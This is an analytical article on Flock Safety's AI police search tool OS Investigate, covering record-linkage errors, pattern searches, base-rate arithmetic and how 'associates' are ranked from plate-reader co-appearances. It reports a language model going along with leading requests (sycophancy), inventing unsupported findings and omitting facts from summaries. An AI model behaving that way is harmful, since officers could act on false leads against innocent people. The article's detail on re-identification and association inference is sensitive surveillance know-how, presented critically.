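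Alex Marthews, who chairs the privacy group Restore The Fourth, gave Kresak a similar hypothetical example, in which an officer asks an AI model for "the top 10 bad guys" in a jurisdiction and acts on the names. He said officers have not had in-depth training in how to question such an answer. The repeat-arrest prompt is at least more precise than his example, since an officer can check an arrest count against the records. It would be much harder to check why the tool picked those three people.

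### Wrong people, old records and absent drivers

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records describe the same person. A plate number with its state is a good identifier when the camera has read it correctly. Names are much less reliable because many people share or change them. A date of birth helps, but if one database lacks it, a father and son with the same name and address are easy to confuse. Phone companies also reassign numbers, so a search can link a number's new owner to a stranger's old online account.

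A workup needs many such links. Suppose each of three workups links five records to a person, and each link has a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifteen links are right is 0.97^15, or about 63%, so more than a third of the time at least one of the three profiles would contain something about somebody else. These percentages are only an illustration, because neither Langley's post nor Perry's article gives an error rate for any step.

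Some records are linked to the right person but out of date. An arrest record may stay in the police database after prosecutors drop the case or a jury acquits. Neither Kresak nor The Next Web lists court records among the tool's sources. If the tool has none, it would find the arrest but miss the outcome unless someone had added it to the police file. Addresses go out of date too, and police who rely on an old one may visit whoever lives there now.

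Flock says Nova addresses this problem by searching the original databases at the time of the request, which reduces the need to keep copies and the risk of outdated information. The search should pick up a correction a clerk made that morning, but it will still return errors that nobody has corrected in the original.

The registered owner may also not have been driving. Parents lend cars to their children, and some buyers are slow to register a used car. According to Gizmodo, OS Investigate filters out buses, semi-trucks, business-owned vans and trailers, which removes many company-owned vehicles. But if a son drives his mother's car to a burglary, the plate still leads to a workup on the mother, and he appears in it as a relative.

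The manufacturer's plate on Joel Feder's test car would have caused a different problem, because an accurate lookup would presumably have led to the manufacturer instead of him. With so little information, a careful tool would report the driver as unidentified.

### Invented and missing findings

Even when every search returns the right records, the model still has to summarize them, and language models sometimes generate statements that their sources do not support, known as hallucinations. Marthews warned that police could arrest innocent people because of such an error. The error could be as small as calling a man a burglary suspect when the police report records only that officers questioned him about the burglary.

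Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose a search returns a man's three arrests and a note that prosecutors dropped two of the cases, but the summary mentions only the arrests. An officer who checks each sentence of the summary against the records will find no errors, and will learn about the dropped cases only by reading the records in full.

George Cheng, whose company Code Four sells AI software to police, told Kresak that such tools should cite their sources and that an officer should take responsibility for whatever the software drafts. Cheng thinks an AI search should begin with the records of an open case, and his own product works on those records, so he has a commercial interest in that view. His standard is still sensible, because citations would let an officer catch most invented findings quickly. They would do little to reveal missing findings, since a summary cannot cite a record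 that it leaves out.

### Requests that assume an answer

The officer's wording can also change the result. Chad Marlow of the ACLU compared two requests, "Do you see any criminal patterns" and "Find me criminal patterns". He told WIRED that they would "produce two different things", and worried that police could "almost lead the AI in what it does", according to Engadget.

The first request allows the model to answer no, but the second assumes that criminal patterns exist. Language models tend to go along with the assumptions in a request, which researchers call sycophancy. The working loop could make this worse. If the first search finds nothing, the model can call another function with a wider area or a longer period, and in a large enough set of records some innocent person will eventually fit. Buchodi, the researcher who helped WIRED, said that the tool might be quite useful to investigators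 but that many innocent activities could trigger it.

Marlow was talking about what officers might type, but some of Flock's prewritten prompts have the same fault. The witness prompt begins "find me witnesses", although the frequent visitors it finds may have seen nothing. The repeat-arrest prompt specifies three workups regardless of how many people there is good reason to investigate, so an officer who keeps that number will get three profiles even in a quiet month.

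A prewritten prompt can also prevent leading requests, because Flock could word it neutrally and test it before any officer used it. But officers can edit the prompts, and according to Perry, agencies can share the ones that work for them. Officers will probably judge a prompt by whether it produced a lead, so prompts that nearly always produce one could spread fastest, whether or not the leads are good.

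### What it would take to retrace a search

Langley responds to these worries by saying that "a human can recreate everything it does". This is plausible for much of the loop, because function calls are text and Flock can store each one with the records it returned. A detective could then see that the model looked up XMP1289, searched an arrest database for the owner's name and found two James Carters. She could notice that the model had picked the wrong one.

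The stored calls show which functions the model used, but not why it did not use the others or why it selected three people from a list of 200. An officer can ask the model for an explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model reached its result. The same request may also lead to different calls on another day, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

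If Flock stores only the calls, a detective who repeats them two weeks later will find that the camera records from the original search have expired. Storing the results as well would solve this, but it would keep copies of those records past their retention period.

Outsiders could test Langley's claim without using anyone's real records. Flock could give independent testers a copy of OS Investigate connected to a database of invented people. The testers would include records likely to cause errors, such as two men with the same name, an arrest that ended in acquittal, and a car that the owner's daughter drives. They would run each request many times, with both neutral and leading wording, and include some sets of records with no crime to find. They could then count the wrong names, unsupported statements and missing facts to calculate error rates, which Flock has not included in its presentations.

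The testers would then give the stored steps, without the model's answer, to detectives who had not seen the search. If Langley is right, the detectives should reach the same names and find most of the planted errors. The testers should also time the detectives, because officers will want the tool for its one-minute searches, and few will check its work if checking takes all afternoon.

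## How the tool finds vehicles from place, time and movement

A workup starts with a plate or a name. An officer who has neither can run a pattern search by giving OS Investigate a place, a time period and a movement pattern, such as passing the same corner every evening. The tool searches stored camera records and returns the vehicles that match.

| | Plate lookup | Hot-list alert | Pattern search |
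|---|---|---|---|
| What police start with | One plate | A list of wanted plates | A place, a period and a way of moving |
| When the software searches | When an officer asks | Each time a car passes | When an officer asks |
| What police get | Places and times for that plate | Notice that a listed car has passed | A list of cars that fit |

Lookups and alerts are for vehicles that somebody has already picked out, though not always because of a crime. One sample alert on a Flock Safety sales sheet reads "Suspended Student Entered Campus". Even then, a person had to decide to put that student's car on a list. A pattern search returns cars that nobody picked out beforehand, and a driver can end up in the results by making an ordinary trip.

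The tool has 69 prewritten prompts. According to The Next Web, 19 concern patterns and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. Others start from ordinary police work, such as entering a plate and asking which other vehicles the cameras recorded nearby. These counts don't show how often officers use each prompt, and an officer can turn one kind of search into another by editing the text.

An officer can run these 14 searches without a plate number, but the camera records still contain plates, and the software almost certainly relies on them. To tell that a car seen on Monday is the same one seen on Wednesday, it has to match the plate numbers, because a city may have hundreds of white sedans of the same make. A burglar who covers his plate will therefore mostly be missing from a pattern search, while his neighbors with readable plates will still appear in it. The results also include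 plates, so the tool can then look up the owners.

### Searches for witnesses, shoppers and bank visitors

Nobody outside Flock has seen the queries that run when an officer submits one of these prompts, so the steps below are inferred from the wording of the prompts and the fields in a camera record.

For the witness prompt, the officer fills in a neighborhood, a number of days and a daily time window. The software would then probably do the following:

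1. Select the cameras inside the neighborhood.
2. Take their records from the last 14 days and keep those from the chosen hours.
3. Remove buses, trucks and other vehicles that the tool leaves out.
4. Group the remaining records by plate and count them.
5. Sort the plates with the highest count first.

Residents would fill the top of this list, followed by people who work nearby, parents driving children to school and aides who visit elderly patients. If the software counts records, a resident who passes four cameras on the way home will rank above one who passes a single camera, though both drive home every day. Counting days instead would fix this.

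Searching for frequent visitors makes some sense, since a person who drives through a neighborhood most evenings may well have been there on the evening of a crime. But an officer who knows when the crime happened can search for the cars that passed at that time, which should give a better list of witnesses. Looking for frequent visitors helps mainly when police don't know the time, or when the cameras missed a witness's car that day. The prompt names no incident, so none of the five steps connects a driver to one. The same steps would return the same cars if the officer changed "witnesses" to "suspects".

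The prompt covers 14 days, but Flock's default retention period is seven, so an agency using the default could search only the past week. To search the full two weeks, it would have to keep every driver's records for longer.

Engadget, citing WIRED, quotes an unnamed serving police officer who said the witness search made him "slightly uncomfortable", though he still thought police should use every tool they have. Officers use Flock's existing tools to look for people whose only reported conduct is being in a particular place. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 log entries that police labelled as loitering when they pulled footage of people in cars and on foot.

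Another prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. The officer would supply the area or the shops, the minimum number of visits and the period. The software would probably link each shop to one or more cameras, count the different shops where each plate appears, and return the plates with at least three. This might help police find gangs that steal from several stores on one trip. It would also return much of the driving public, including people running errands or delivering groceries in their own cars.

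A plate reader records a car passing a camera, not a visit to a shop. Passing a camera at the entrance to a store's parking lot is nearly the same as visiting the store, but if the camera is at an intersection outside, everyone who drives past will look like a customer. In a shopping center where three stores share one entrance, the software might count a single trip as three visits.

An officer could edit the prompt to look for vehicles that visited several banks in a week. The query would probably be the same, but with banks instead of shops and seven days instead of three. It would return the vehicles of shop owners depositing cash, people who clean several branches, couples comparing mortgages, and people who commute along a street with many banks. Fewer people visit several banks than several shops, so the list should be shorter. But bank robbers are also much rarer than shoplifters,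 so the proportion of offenders on the list may be no higher.

Both searches work better if police already know of particular crimes. After three robberies, for instance, a detective could look for cars that passed all three places in the days before, when the robbers may have been scouting them.

### Which vehicles the tool leaves out

Gizmodo points out that OS Investigate focuses its searches on private vehicles by filtering out buses, semi-trucks, business-owned vans and trailers. The filter is practical because buses and parcel vans would otherwise fill the top of any list of frequent visitors. A city bus, for example, passes the same cameras all day.

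The software could recognize a bus or a semi-truck from the photograph, although it will sometimes get the type wrong. A photograph is less useful for telling whether a business owns a van. Lettering on the side might show this, but for a plain white van the software would need registration or commercial records. Gizmodo does not report which method Flock uses.

The filter removes company vans, but many people who drive their own cars all day for work stay in the results. They include home-care aides, real estate agents, cleaners, ride-hailing drivers and people who deliver meals. Their movements look much like those of the vans, with many stops, repeated routes and odd hours, so a courier who uses her own car may rank near the top.

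Some offenders will benefit from the filter too. A thief who uses his employer's van, or steals one from a plumber, could disappear from the results without covering his plate. An officer who doesn't know about the filter might take the van's absence to mean it was never there.

### Why most matches would be innocent

Even a pattern that fits most offenders will usually return far more innocent people, because there are so many more of them. Suppose cameras in a city have recorded 200,000 vehicles, ten of which belong to a gang of thieves. If eight of those ten fit the pattern police search for, and so do 5% of the other vehicles, the search will return the eight thieves' cars and about 10,000 others. These numbers are illustrative, and the true share of vehicles that visit three shops in three days could easily be above 5%.

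The pattern is still informative. It is 16 times as common among the thieves as among other drivers (80% divided by 5%), so it raises the chance that a car belongs to a thief from 1 in 20,000 for a car picked at random to about 1 in 1,250 for a car on the list. But more than 99.9% of the cars on the list belong to innocent people.

A second condition can remove most of the innocent drivers' cars from the list. Police might also require that a camera recorded the car near a particular theft within half an hour of it. If 1% of the innocent drivers' cars and seven of the eight thieves' cars meet that condition, the list shrinks to 100 innocent drivers' cars and seven thieves' cars.

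| Vehicles | Innocent | Thieves' | Chance that one belongs to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded vehicles | 199,990 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Those that fit the pattern | About 10,000 | 8 | About 1 in 1,250 |
| Those also near a known theft | About 100 | 7 | About 1 in 15 |

This works so well only if the two conditions are independent, meaning that an innocent driver who meets the first is no more likely than anyone else to meet the second. Often they won't be. People who visit many shops in a district spend more time there, so they are more likely to be nearby when somebody steals from one. If 10% of the innocent cars on the list were near the theft, instead of 1%, about 1,000 of them would remain on the list alongside the same seven thieves.

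An officer may never see how long the full list is. Suppose the tool shows 50 of the 10,008 cars. Unless it ranks them by something that separates thieves from shoppers, there is about a 96% chance that none of the 50 belongs to a thief. The screen would look much the same if no thieves had been in the city, since the 5% of other drivers would still match. Critics cited by The Next Web similarly complain that officers who use a prewritten prompt may mistake a weak statistical match for an ordinary database result. Flock could reduce this risk by showing the total number of matches before any plates, so that an officer who saw 10,000 would know to add another condition.

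### Why a few exact sightings can single out one car

A few exact places and times may fit only one driver, while a loose pattern fits thousands. The best-known evidence is a 2013 study of mobile phones. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analyzed 15 months of data from about 1.5 million people in a small European country, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Unique in the crowd*. The records showed the hour and each phone's rough location, based on the antenna it used. Four combinations of place and hour were enough to single out 95% of the people.

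Researchers call this measure unicity. To calculate it, they pick a few points at random from one person's trace and count how many traces in the collection contain all of them. If only one does, the points single that person out. Thousands of people may have been near one antenna at six on Monday evening, but far fewer were also near another at eight on Tuesday morning, and each further point removes most of those who are left.

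*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tests some researchers' objection that people stand out in these studies only because the datasets are small. In three months of phone records from a million people, two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. The paper's model predicts that four points would still single out 93% in a population of 60 million. The mathematically proven minimum is much lower, at 22%, but it rises to 87% with five points.

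El Emam, one of the objectors, had estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a collection of about 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that his method always gives the lowest possible estimate. When they used it on a smaller sample to predict what share of a million people two points would single out, it gave 30%, but the true figure was about 70%.

A few plate-reader records can also single out a vehicle. *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (Gao, Sun and Cai, 2019) used a month of records from 516 camera sites in Guangzhou, China, covering 14 million vehicles. Five records singled out about 90% of a random sample of 100,000 vehicles, even when the researchers kept only the half-day in which each record fell. The share would be lower for all 14 million, because the researchers found that the number of vehicles matching a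 single record grew in proportion to the sample size.

Gao and colleagues also found that scattered records identify a car better than consecutive ones, which makes sense because cars on the same highway pass the same cameras in the same order. Two crimes on opposite sides of a city should therefore narrow a detective's search more than two sightings along one road.

*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), a newer study of 100,000 people's movements in Japan, found that one point was enough to single out about 13% of people, and two points were enough for about 97%.

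These studies ask whether someone can be recognized in records without names. Police searching for a car have the reverse problem, since their records contain the plate but they don't know which one they want. The same mathematics applies. Suppose two robberies occur in the city of 200,000 vehicles, and a camera near each one records 300 cars within half an hour. If trips are independent, the expected number of innocent cars recorded at both is less than one (200,000 × 0.0015 × 0.0015 = 0.45). With a third robbery, it falls below one in a thousand. A driver whose job takes her to all three places could still appear in the results, but police would have few people to rule out.

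The shop prompt also requires three sightings, but it accepts any three shops at any time within three days, so it loses most of this precision.

The same precision can expose drivers whom police have no reason to look for. Someone with access to the records who knows where a woman was on two or three evenings might find her car without knowing her plate number. Removing plate numbers from the records would not fully solve this, because movements can also lead to a name. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 people in Switzerland who had agreed to take part. AI agents then searched the public web for whoever lived and worked there. They correctly named 18 of the 43 and gave a wrong name in one case. The process took an average of 17 minutes and cost an average of $2.24 per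 person. Plate reader records would usually reveal a home address less reliably than phone locations, because the cameras record cars on public roads, not in driveways.

### The Bay Bridge search

Flock's best example of a pattern search is the Bay Bridge search that Langley described, because the crime is known and its perpetrators should be among the cars on the bridge. The pattern also comes from watching these suspects rather than from a general theory of how thieves drive, so nearly all of these suspects should fit it.

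Plenty of other people cross a bridge every night, including nurses, bartenders and cleaners on late shifts. If 500 cars cross at the right hours and six of them belong to the thieves, about one match in 83 is a thief's car. That is much better than one in 1,250, but still too low to justify treating any one driver as a suspect.

The investigator could then add the places and times of the thefts. If 1% of the innocent regulars passed near a theft at the right time, the list would contain about five innocent cars and the thieves' six. The investigator could look into all eleven carefully and explain why each was on the list, which would be hard to do for a shopper who had visited three stores.

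### Flock's earlier alerts on movement

Flock offered tools for finding vehicles by their movements before OS Investigate. In *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, Schneier cites a 2024 company presentation that offered police a "multi geo search" and a way to find vehicles that seemed to be moving together. In February 2025, the company announced Multi-State Insights, its multi-state alert for suspect vehicles.

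Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) presents this feature as a way to uncover trafficking and organized retail theft, and gives March 1, 2025, as its release date. It also describes Plate Swap Insights, which finds plates that cameras have recorded on more than one vehicle within 30 days. That pattern is much closer to evidence of an offense, because a plate should stay on one car. But if a camera misreads one car's plate as another's, the records will show one plate on two vehicles even though nobody swapped plates.

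In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, ACLU analyst Stanley (2025) objected to Multi-State Insights and to Flock's search for vehicles seen at multiple locations. He argued that police now use the cameras "to generate suspicion itself" as well as to follow up on existing suspicions. He said that judging a driver's movements automatically is quite different from an officer on the street reacting to something odd.

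Stanley's objection to the multi-state alert depends on what Flock means by "suspect vehicles", which its announcement doesn't define. If they are cars already on a hot list, the alert only adds their travel between states to an existing suspicion. If crossing a state line helps to make a car suspect, Stanley is right, and the software could flag people for driving to work in a metropolitan area that spans two states.

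With the multi-state alert, police also learn about a vehicle without searching for it. For the pattern searches reported in OS Investigate, an officer has to choose a place and a pattern and submit the request. But Langley has shown the tool building hot lists automatically, and an alert built from the results of a pattern search would remove much of this difference.

### Suspicion and the check that follows

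After WIRED's article, Stanley told Kresak that OS Investigate crosses a line from investigating suspicious people to "deciding who is suspicious". Noel Pichardo, the former police officer, said what he saw sounded "completely insane". Chad Marlow, also of the ACLU, said the danger is that officers will go looking for crimes they have no reason to suspect.

In 2025, Stanley asked whether anyone knows of movement patterns typical of crime that don't match far more innocent people than criminals. The arithmetic suggests that a few such patterns exist, mainly those built from the exact places and times of known crimes. Neither Langley's post nor Flock's 2025 announcement gives any evidence that a general pattern, such as visiting several shops, can avoid matching far more innocent people.

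Stanley also feared that an algorithm trained on past criminal records would treat people from poor neighborhoods as more suspicious. This concern applies less to OS Investigate because, in the reported prompts, Flock or an officer writes the pattern, rather than an algorithm learning it from old cases. Bias could still come from which neighborhoods officers search and where the cameras are.

Langley answers that the tool only produces leads, which detectives then confirm. This is a good answer for the eleven cars on the bridge, but nobody can check 10,000 cars, so an officer with that many will need some way to choose which ones to check.

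One easy way to narrow the list is to check the owners for earlier arrests. Suppose that 2% of the innocent owners on the shop list have an arrest for theft, as do four of the eight thieves. The officer now has about 200 innocent people and four thieves. The odds are better, but the check has removed half the thieves, and the 200 innocent people draw attention only because they have an old arrest and shopped there. The officer also has to look up the name and history of everyone on the list before there is any good reason to suspect them.

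Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, investigated a similar US Border Patrol program that has used plate readers in this way for about a decade. An algorithm flags cars by where they came from, where they are going and which route they take. Federal agents may then tip off local police, who find a traffic violation as a reason to stop the driver. The program is separate from OS Investigate, although the Border Patrol for a time had access to at least 1,600 Flock cameras.

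Alek Schott's trip shows how little it can take for a driver to be stopped. In 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and went to a business meeting with a colleague. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies stopped him on his way home, held him beside the road for more than an hour and searched his car, but found nothing. In 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver named Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for going 50 in a 45 mph zone, and arrested him over cash that his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, but his employer estimates spending $20,000 on legal fees.

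In both cases officers checked the lead with a roadside search. Accounts differ widely on how often such searches find anything. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful interdiction that came from plate patterns alone. After the search of Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing.

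These accounts may not contradict each other. An experienced agent who picks a few cars on a known smuggling road is far more likely to be right than software that flags unusual trips across a whole state, and he may be counting only the cars he chose to stop. To settle the matter, the Border Patrol would have to count every car the algorithm flagged, including those that agents ignored, and compare that total with the number of cars in which officers found something.

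## How the tool ranks a driver's associates

Besides pattern searches, OS Investigate can search for cars that repeatedly appear near one with a known plate. The tool labels those cars, or their drivers, the target's "associates". In police work, an associate is usually someone a suspect knows or works with, but a plate reader can show only that two cars passed the same place at about the same time.

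### The reported rule

WIRED found the ranking rule in Flock's code. As reported, the tool takes a target plate and counts the other plates that the same cameras recorded within two minutes of it. Each such pair of sightings is a co-appearance. The tool keeps plates with at least three co-appearances and a confidence score above 0.75, and returns up to 20. In pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary English, the simplest version looks like this:

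```
for each sighting of the target plate:
    find other plates at the same camera within 2 minutes
    drop those with a confidence score of 0.75 or less
    add 1 to the count of each plate that remains

keep plates with a count of 3 or more
sort them, highest count first
return the first 20
```

Suppose an officer enters XMP1289, the invented Toyota's plate. A camera recorded the car on Main Street at 5:42 p.m., so the software would add one to the count of every other car that passed the camera between 5:40 and 5:44. It would then do the same for each of the Toyota's other sightings.

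A database can do this without any AI. The language model may then look up the plates' owners, which turns a count of passing cars into a list of named people. An officer who reads only the summary may not learn that some of those people were included on the basis of three sightings.

### What the reports leave open

"Within two minutes" could mean two minutes on each side of the target or two minutes in total. The first reading gives a four-minute window, which includes about twice as many passing strangers as the second.

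The 0.75 could be a score for the plate reading, as in the pseudocode. As a cutoff, it would be looser than the one Langley described for alerts, but it would do little harm here because random misreads rarely repeat. The 0.75 could instead be a score for the link between the two vehicles. In that case, Flock has a formula for link strength that nobody has described, and the count of three may be only a first filter.

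The reports also leave unclear whether the tool counts three cameras on one trip as three co-appearances, and whether it discounts busy roads. A careful designer would account for both, and Flock may do so on its servers. The calculations below assume a window of two minutes on each side, a separate count for each camera and no discount for traffic. If Flock does more than this, the real lists will be better than the ones calculated here.

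### How often strangers would qualify

A target and an unrelated commuter may each pass the same camera every workday. In *Using automatic number plate recognition data to investigate the regularity*, McLeod, Cherrett and colleagues (2017) looked for such regular drivers in records from 22 cameras in Dorset, England. They measured regularity partly by the standard deviation of a driver's arrival times, or how widely the times spread around their average.

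Suppose both drivers have the same average arrival time, and their times vary independently, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Each driver then arrives within 10 minutes of the average on about two days in three. The gap between the two cars has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 minutes, so they pass within two minutes of each other on about 11% of days.

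Over 20 workdays they would co-appear 2.2 times on average. There is a 9.2% chance that they never co-appear, a 23.3% chance that they do so exactly once and a 28.1% chance that they do so exactly twice, which leaves a 39.4% chance of three or more co-appearances. If 500 such commuters use the road, nearly 200 of them qualify for 20 places.

Sorting by count doesn't solve the problem. About 33 of the 500 would co-appear with the target five times or more, enough to fill the list. An accomplice who drove with the target past a camera on four nights that month would not make it.

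Shortening the period to five workdays, about as many as Flock's default retention period contains, cuts the chance of three or more co-appearances to 1.2%, or six of the 500 commuters. As the table shows, this reduction depends on the details that the reports leave open.

| How the software counts, and how the 500 strangers drive | Qualify over 5 workdays | Qualify over 20 workdays |
|---|---|---|
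| Two minutes each side, one camera a day | 6 | 197 |
| One minute each side, one camera a day | About 1 | 50 |
| Two minutes each side, one camera in the morning and one in the evening | 47 | 421 |
| Two minutes each side, three cameras on the same trip, each counted | 225 | 454 |

The strongest assumption is that all 500 strangers have the same average arrival time as the target, but small differences would not change the result much. If a stranger usually arrives 10 minutes later than the target, the daily chance of a co-appearance drops only to about 9%. About a quarter of such strangers would still qualify over 20 workdays, though hardly any would if the gap were 30 minutes.

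Researchers have found the same effect in mobile phone records. Psychologist Stanley Milgram used the term "familiar strangers" for people who see each other repeatedly in daily life but never interact. Leng, Santistevan and Pentland (2021), in *Understanding collective regularity in human mobility as a familiar stranger phenomenon*, looked for them in a month of records from Andorra. They counted an encounter whenever two phones used the same tower within 15 minutes, and kept the pairs who had never called or texted each other. These pairs tended to cross paths again at the same hour the next day, or some days or weeks later, because both kept to their routines. Some of them probably did know each other, since colleagues who never phone each other would count as strangers, but few people can know everyone whose commute matches theirs.

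### How one trip could be enough

In the last row of the table, one ordinary morning drive is enough to fill the list, so a seven-day limit on records gives no protection. If a road carries 1,500 cars an hour in one direction, about 100 other cars pass the first camera within two minutes before or after the target. If 20 of them stay on the road past two more cameras and keep roughly the same distance from the target, each has three co-appearances within a few minutes.

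Research shows that software can easily find groups of vehicles in normal traffic. *Mining Platoon Patterns from Traffic Videos* (Bei, Ma et al., 2024) defines a group by the number of vehicles, the number of cameras they all pass and the longest time allowed between them at each camera. The definition also allows a few cameras to miss a car, for instance because a truck blocked the view. The paper's main accuracy test required two vehicles, three cameras and a gap of at most 60 seconds. Flock's code has a similar rule with a longer window.

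They ran the test on street video from an American city, with 337 vehicles over about five minutes. Of the groups their software found, 82.6% matched a real one, and it found 85.5% of the real groups. When they required every consecutive camera to have recorded both cars, the share of matches rose only to 86.1%, while the share of real groups found fell to 61.7%.

Those are good results, but the test counted a group as "real" if its vehicles had followed the same route close together. The cameras tracked each vehicle for an average of 59 seconds, so any two cars on the same stretch of road had a fair chance of being grouped. A police department would be wrong to read "83% accurate" as the chance that two drivers know each other.

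### Better ways to score a link

The obvious fix is to compare the number of co-appearances with the number expected by chance. Lawlor, Rabbat and Sider (2022) argue for this in principle in *Detecting Convoys Using License Plate Recognition Data*. They define a convoy as two or more vehicles with highly correlated movements, and write that a suitable definition should be relative to background traffic, which changes with place and time. Their research received funding from Genetec, which sells plate readers, so the idea has been available to the industry for some time.

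In the commuter example, chance alone produces 2.2 co-appearances in 20 workdays, so a stranger with five has about twice the expected number. The accomplice drove with the target on four nights. If those drives were at 2 a.m. on a quiet road, where chance would produce only 0.01 co-appearances in the same period, four is 400 times the expected number. The accomplice, whom the simple rule left off the list, would then move to the top.

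Dividing the actual number of meetings by the expected number can rank a coincidence above the accomplice. A car that meets the target once, when the expected number is 0.001, would score 1,000 and beat the accomplice. In a city with 200,000 cars, about 200 such coincidences would occur. It is safer to calculate how likely a count that high would be by chance. That probability is about 1 in 1,000 for the single meeting and less than one in a billion for the accomplice.

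The same method gives a sensible cutoff for the commuters of eight co-appearances in 20 workdays, instead of three. On average, fewer than one of the 500 strangers would reach it. No single cutoff works everywhere, because eight is too strict for a quiet road at night and could be too loose for a longer period.

Software can also weight each co-appearance by how crowded the place was. One simple way is to divide one point among all the other cars in the window, so each of 100 cars at rush hour gets 0.01 points and each of two cars at 2 a.m. gets half a point. In *EBM*, Pham, Shahabi and Liu give the example of two people who may meet very often without knowing each other because they study at the same popular library at the same time every day. A few meetings in a small private place are better evidence of friendship. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* summarizes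 an earlier comparison with Facebook friendships, which also found that meetings in places with many different visitors are weaker evidence of friendship.

Pham and colleagues also reward variety. Their measure takes the share *p* of a pair's meetings that happened at each place and calculates

D = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

which works out as the effective number of places where the two met. Five meetings at five places give a score of 5. If two of the five meetings were at the same place, the score is about 3.8, and if all were at one place it is 1. The commuter who meets the target at one camera therefore scores 1, whether they coincide three times or thirty.

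Used alone, this measure would make the one-trip problem worse, because three cameras along one road count as three places. The software has to group sightings into trips first and count each trip once. *Clustering Vehicles based on Trips Identified from Automatic Number Plate Recognition*, by Pinto Silva, Forshaw and McGough, presents a method for deriving trips from plate sightings at fixed cameras in the Tyne and Wear region of England. Applying that method to Flock's rule would turn the last row of the table back into the first.

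In the Andorran records, pairs of strangers who met on weekdays were less likely to meet at weekends, and vice versa. This suggests that joint appearances on a Tuesday morning and late on a Saturday night are better evidence that two cars are linked than joint appearances on three Tuesdays.

None of this requires police to keep records longer. To estimate how many co-appearances would happen by chance, the software mostly needs an hourly count of cars passing each camera, which an agency could keep after deleting the plates. The software would need longer records only to learn each driver's routine, and improving the associate scores would be a poor reason to keep them.

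### What shared places reveal about relationships

A count of shared places can be strong evidence that two people know each other. In 2010, David Crandall and colleagues used about 38 million photographs that half a million people had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They divided the map into cells, counted the cells in which two people had taken photographs at about the same time, and checked whether the two were contacts on the site. Knight reports in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* that pairs with three such coincidences had a 5% chance of being contacts, about 300 times the baseline. Pairs with five coincidences had about a 60% chance when the cells were about 100 kilometers wide and the photographs were taken up to a day apart.

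In the first result, three coincidences greatly increased the chance that two people were contacts, but 95% of the pairs with three coincidences were not. Some of those pairs may have been friends who hadn't linked their accounts, though probably not most. Crandall's team also counted different places, so two people who photographed the same square every morning would have counted as one coincidence. Commuters who passed the same single camera every day would never reach three.

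A simple model in the study explains why the same number of coincidences can be strong evidence of friendship in one setting and weak evidence in another. The model assumes that friends go somewhere together on 5% of days and otherwise move independently. If strangers coincide with probability *p* on any day, each coincidence multiplies the odds that two people are friends by (0.05 + 0.95*p*)/*p*, and each day apart multiplies them by 0.95.

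With 100 equally likely places, strangers coincide on 1% of days, so each coincidence multiplies the odds that two drivers know each other by about 6. Three coincidences in 20 days raise those odds 88-fold, after allowing for the 17 days apart. At the commuters' camera, strangers coincide on 11% of days, and each coincidence multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The same 20-day record then raises the odds by just 13%, so an officer learns almost nothing about whether the two drivers know each other.

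Later studies improved on simple counts. Pham and colleagues tested their model on Gowalla, a social network where users announced their arrival at a place by "checking in". When the model used only the variety of places where two people met, 96.5% of the friendships it inferred were real, but it missed many others because people checked in too rarely. Adding the weight for quiet places let it find 1.8 times as many friendships. *Role of Temporal Diversity in Inferring Social Ties Based on Spatio-Temporal Data* (2016) extends the idea to the variety of times at which people meet.

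Gowalla's data suit this purpose much better than a plate reader's, because a user who checked in at a café had chosen to be there, while a driver on Main Street is usually going somewhere else.

Relationships are harder to infer from location within a group whose members are always near each other. Malik, Doryab and colleagues (2020), in *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?*, used phone locations to detect friendships among members of a fraternity and did 30% better than a random baseline. This accuracy is useful for research, but it is a weak basis for telling an officer which of a man's housemates is his friend.

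Leng and colleagues provide the best evidence for counting encounters. On average, the more often two strangers met in Andorra, the fewer links separated them in the network of calls and texts. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the distances at random. So repeated encounters contain some information about social ties, even among people with no direct contact. This supports using a count to decide where to look next, but not to call someone an associate.

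### Earlier tools for finding travel companions

Flock's earlier Convoy Search, also marketed as "Linked Vehicles", did a similar job. Stanley objected in 2025 that it put the company "squarely in the business of tracking people's associations". The August reports gave the thresholds, which were not in that marketing.

Other companies have offered similar searches. Vigilant Solutions, a plate-reader company that Motorola Solutions later bought, offered police an "associate analysis" for finding vehicles often seen near a target. i2 Group's *Convoy Analysis*, a manual page for investigation software, describes a search that takes one or more target plates and a range of dates and looks for unknown vehicles travelling with them. Its suggested uses include finding cars that follow cash vans or accompany stolen vehicles.

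*Flock Competitor Using Repo Men, Tow Truck Drivers For Surveillance* (Boguslaw and Segal, 2026) describes a sales video for a police product from LexisNexis, a data broker. According to the article, the product can show where a person sleeps, eats and works, along with "the friends and family whose vehicles are spotted near the target vehicle". If this is right, such a search is partly meant to find relatives.

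The best-known predecessor is CO-TRAVELER, a set of National Security Agency tools that the *Washington Post* described in December 2013, using documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The tools searched mobile phone locations for people whose movements crossed those of known intelligence targets, to find associates the agency did not yet know about. OS Investigate would give a local detective a search with the same purpose, though with far fewer sightings of each person.

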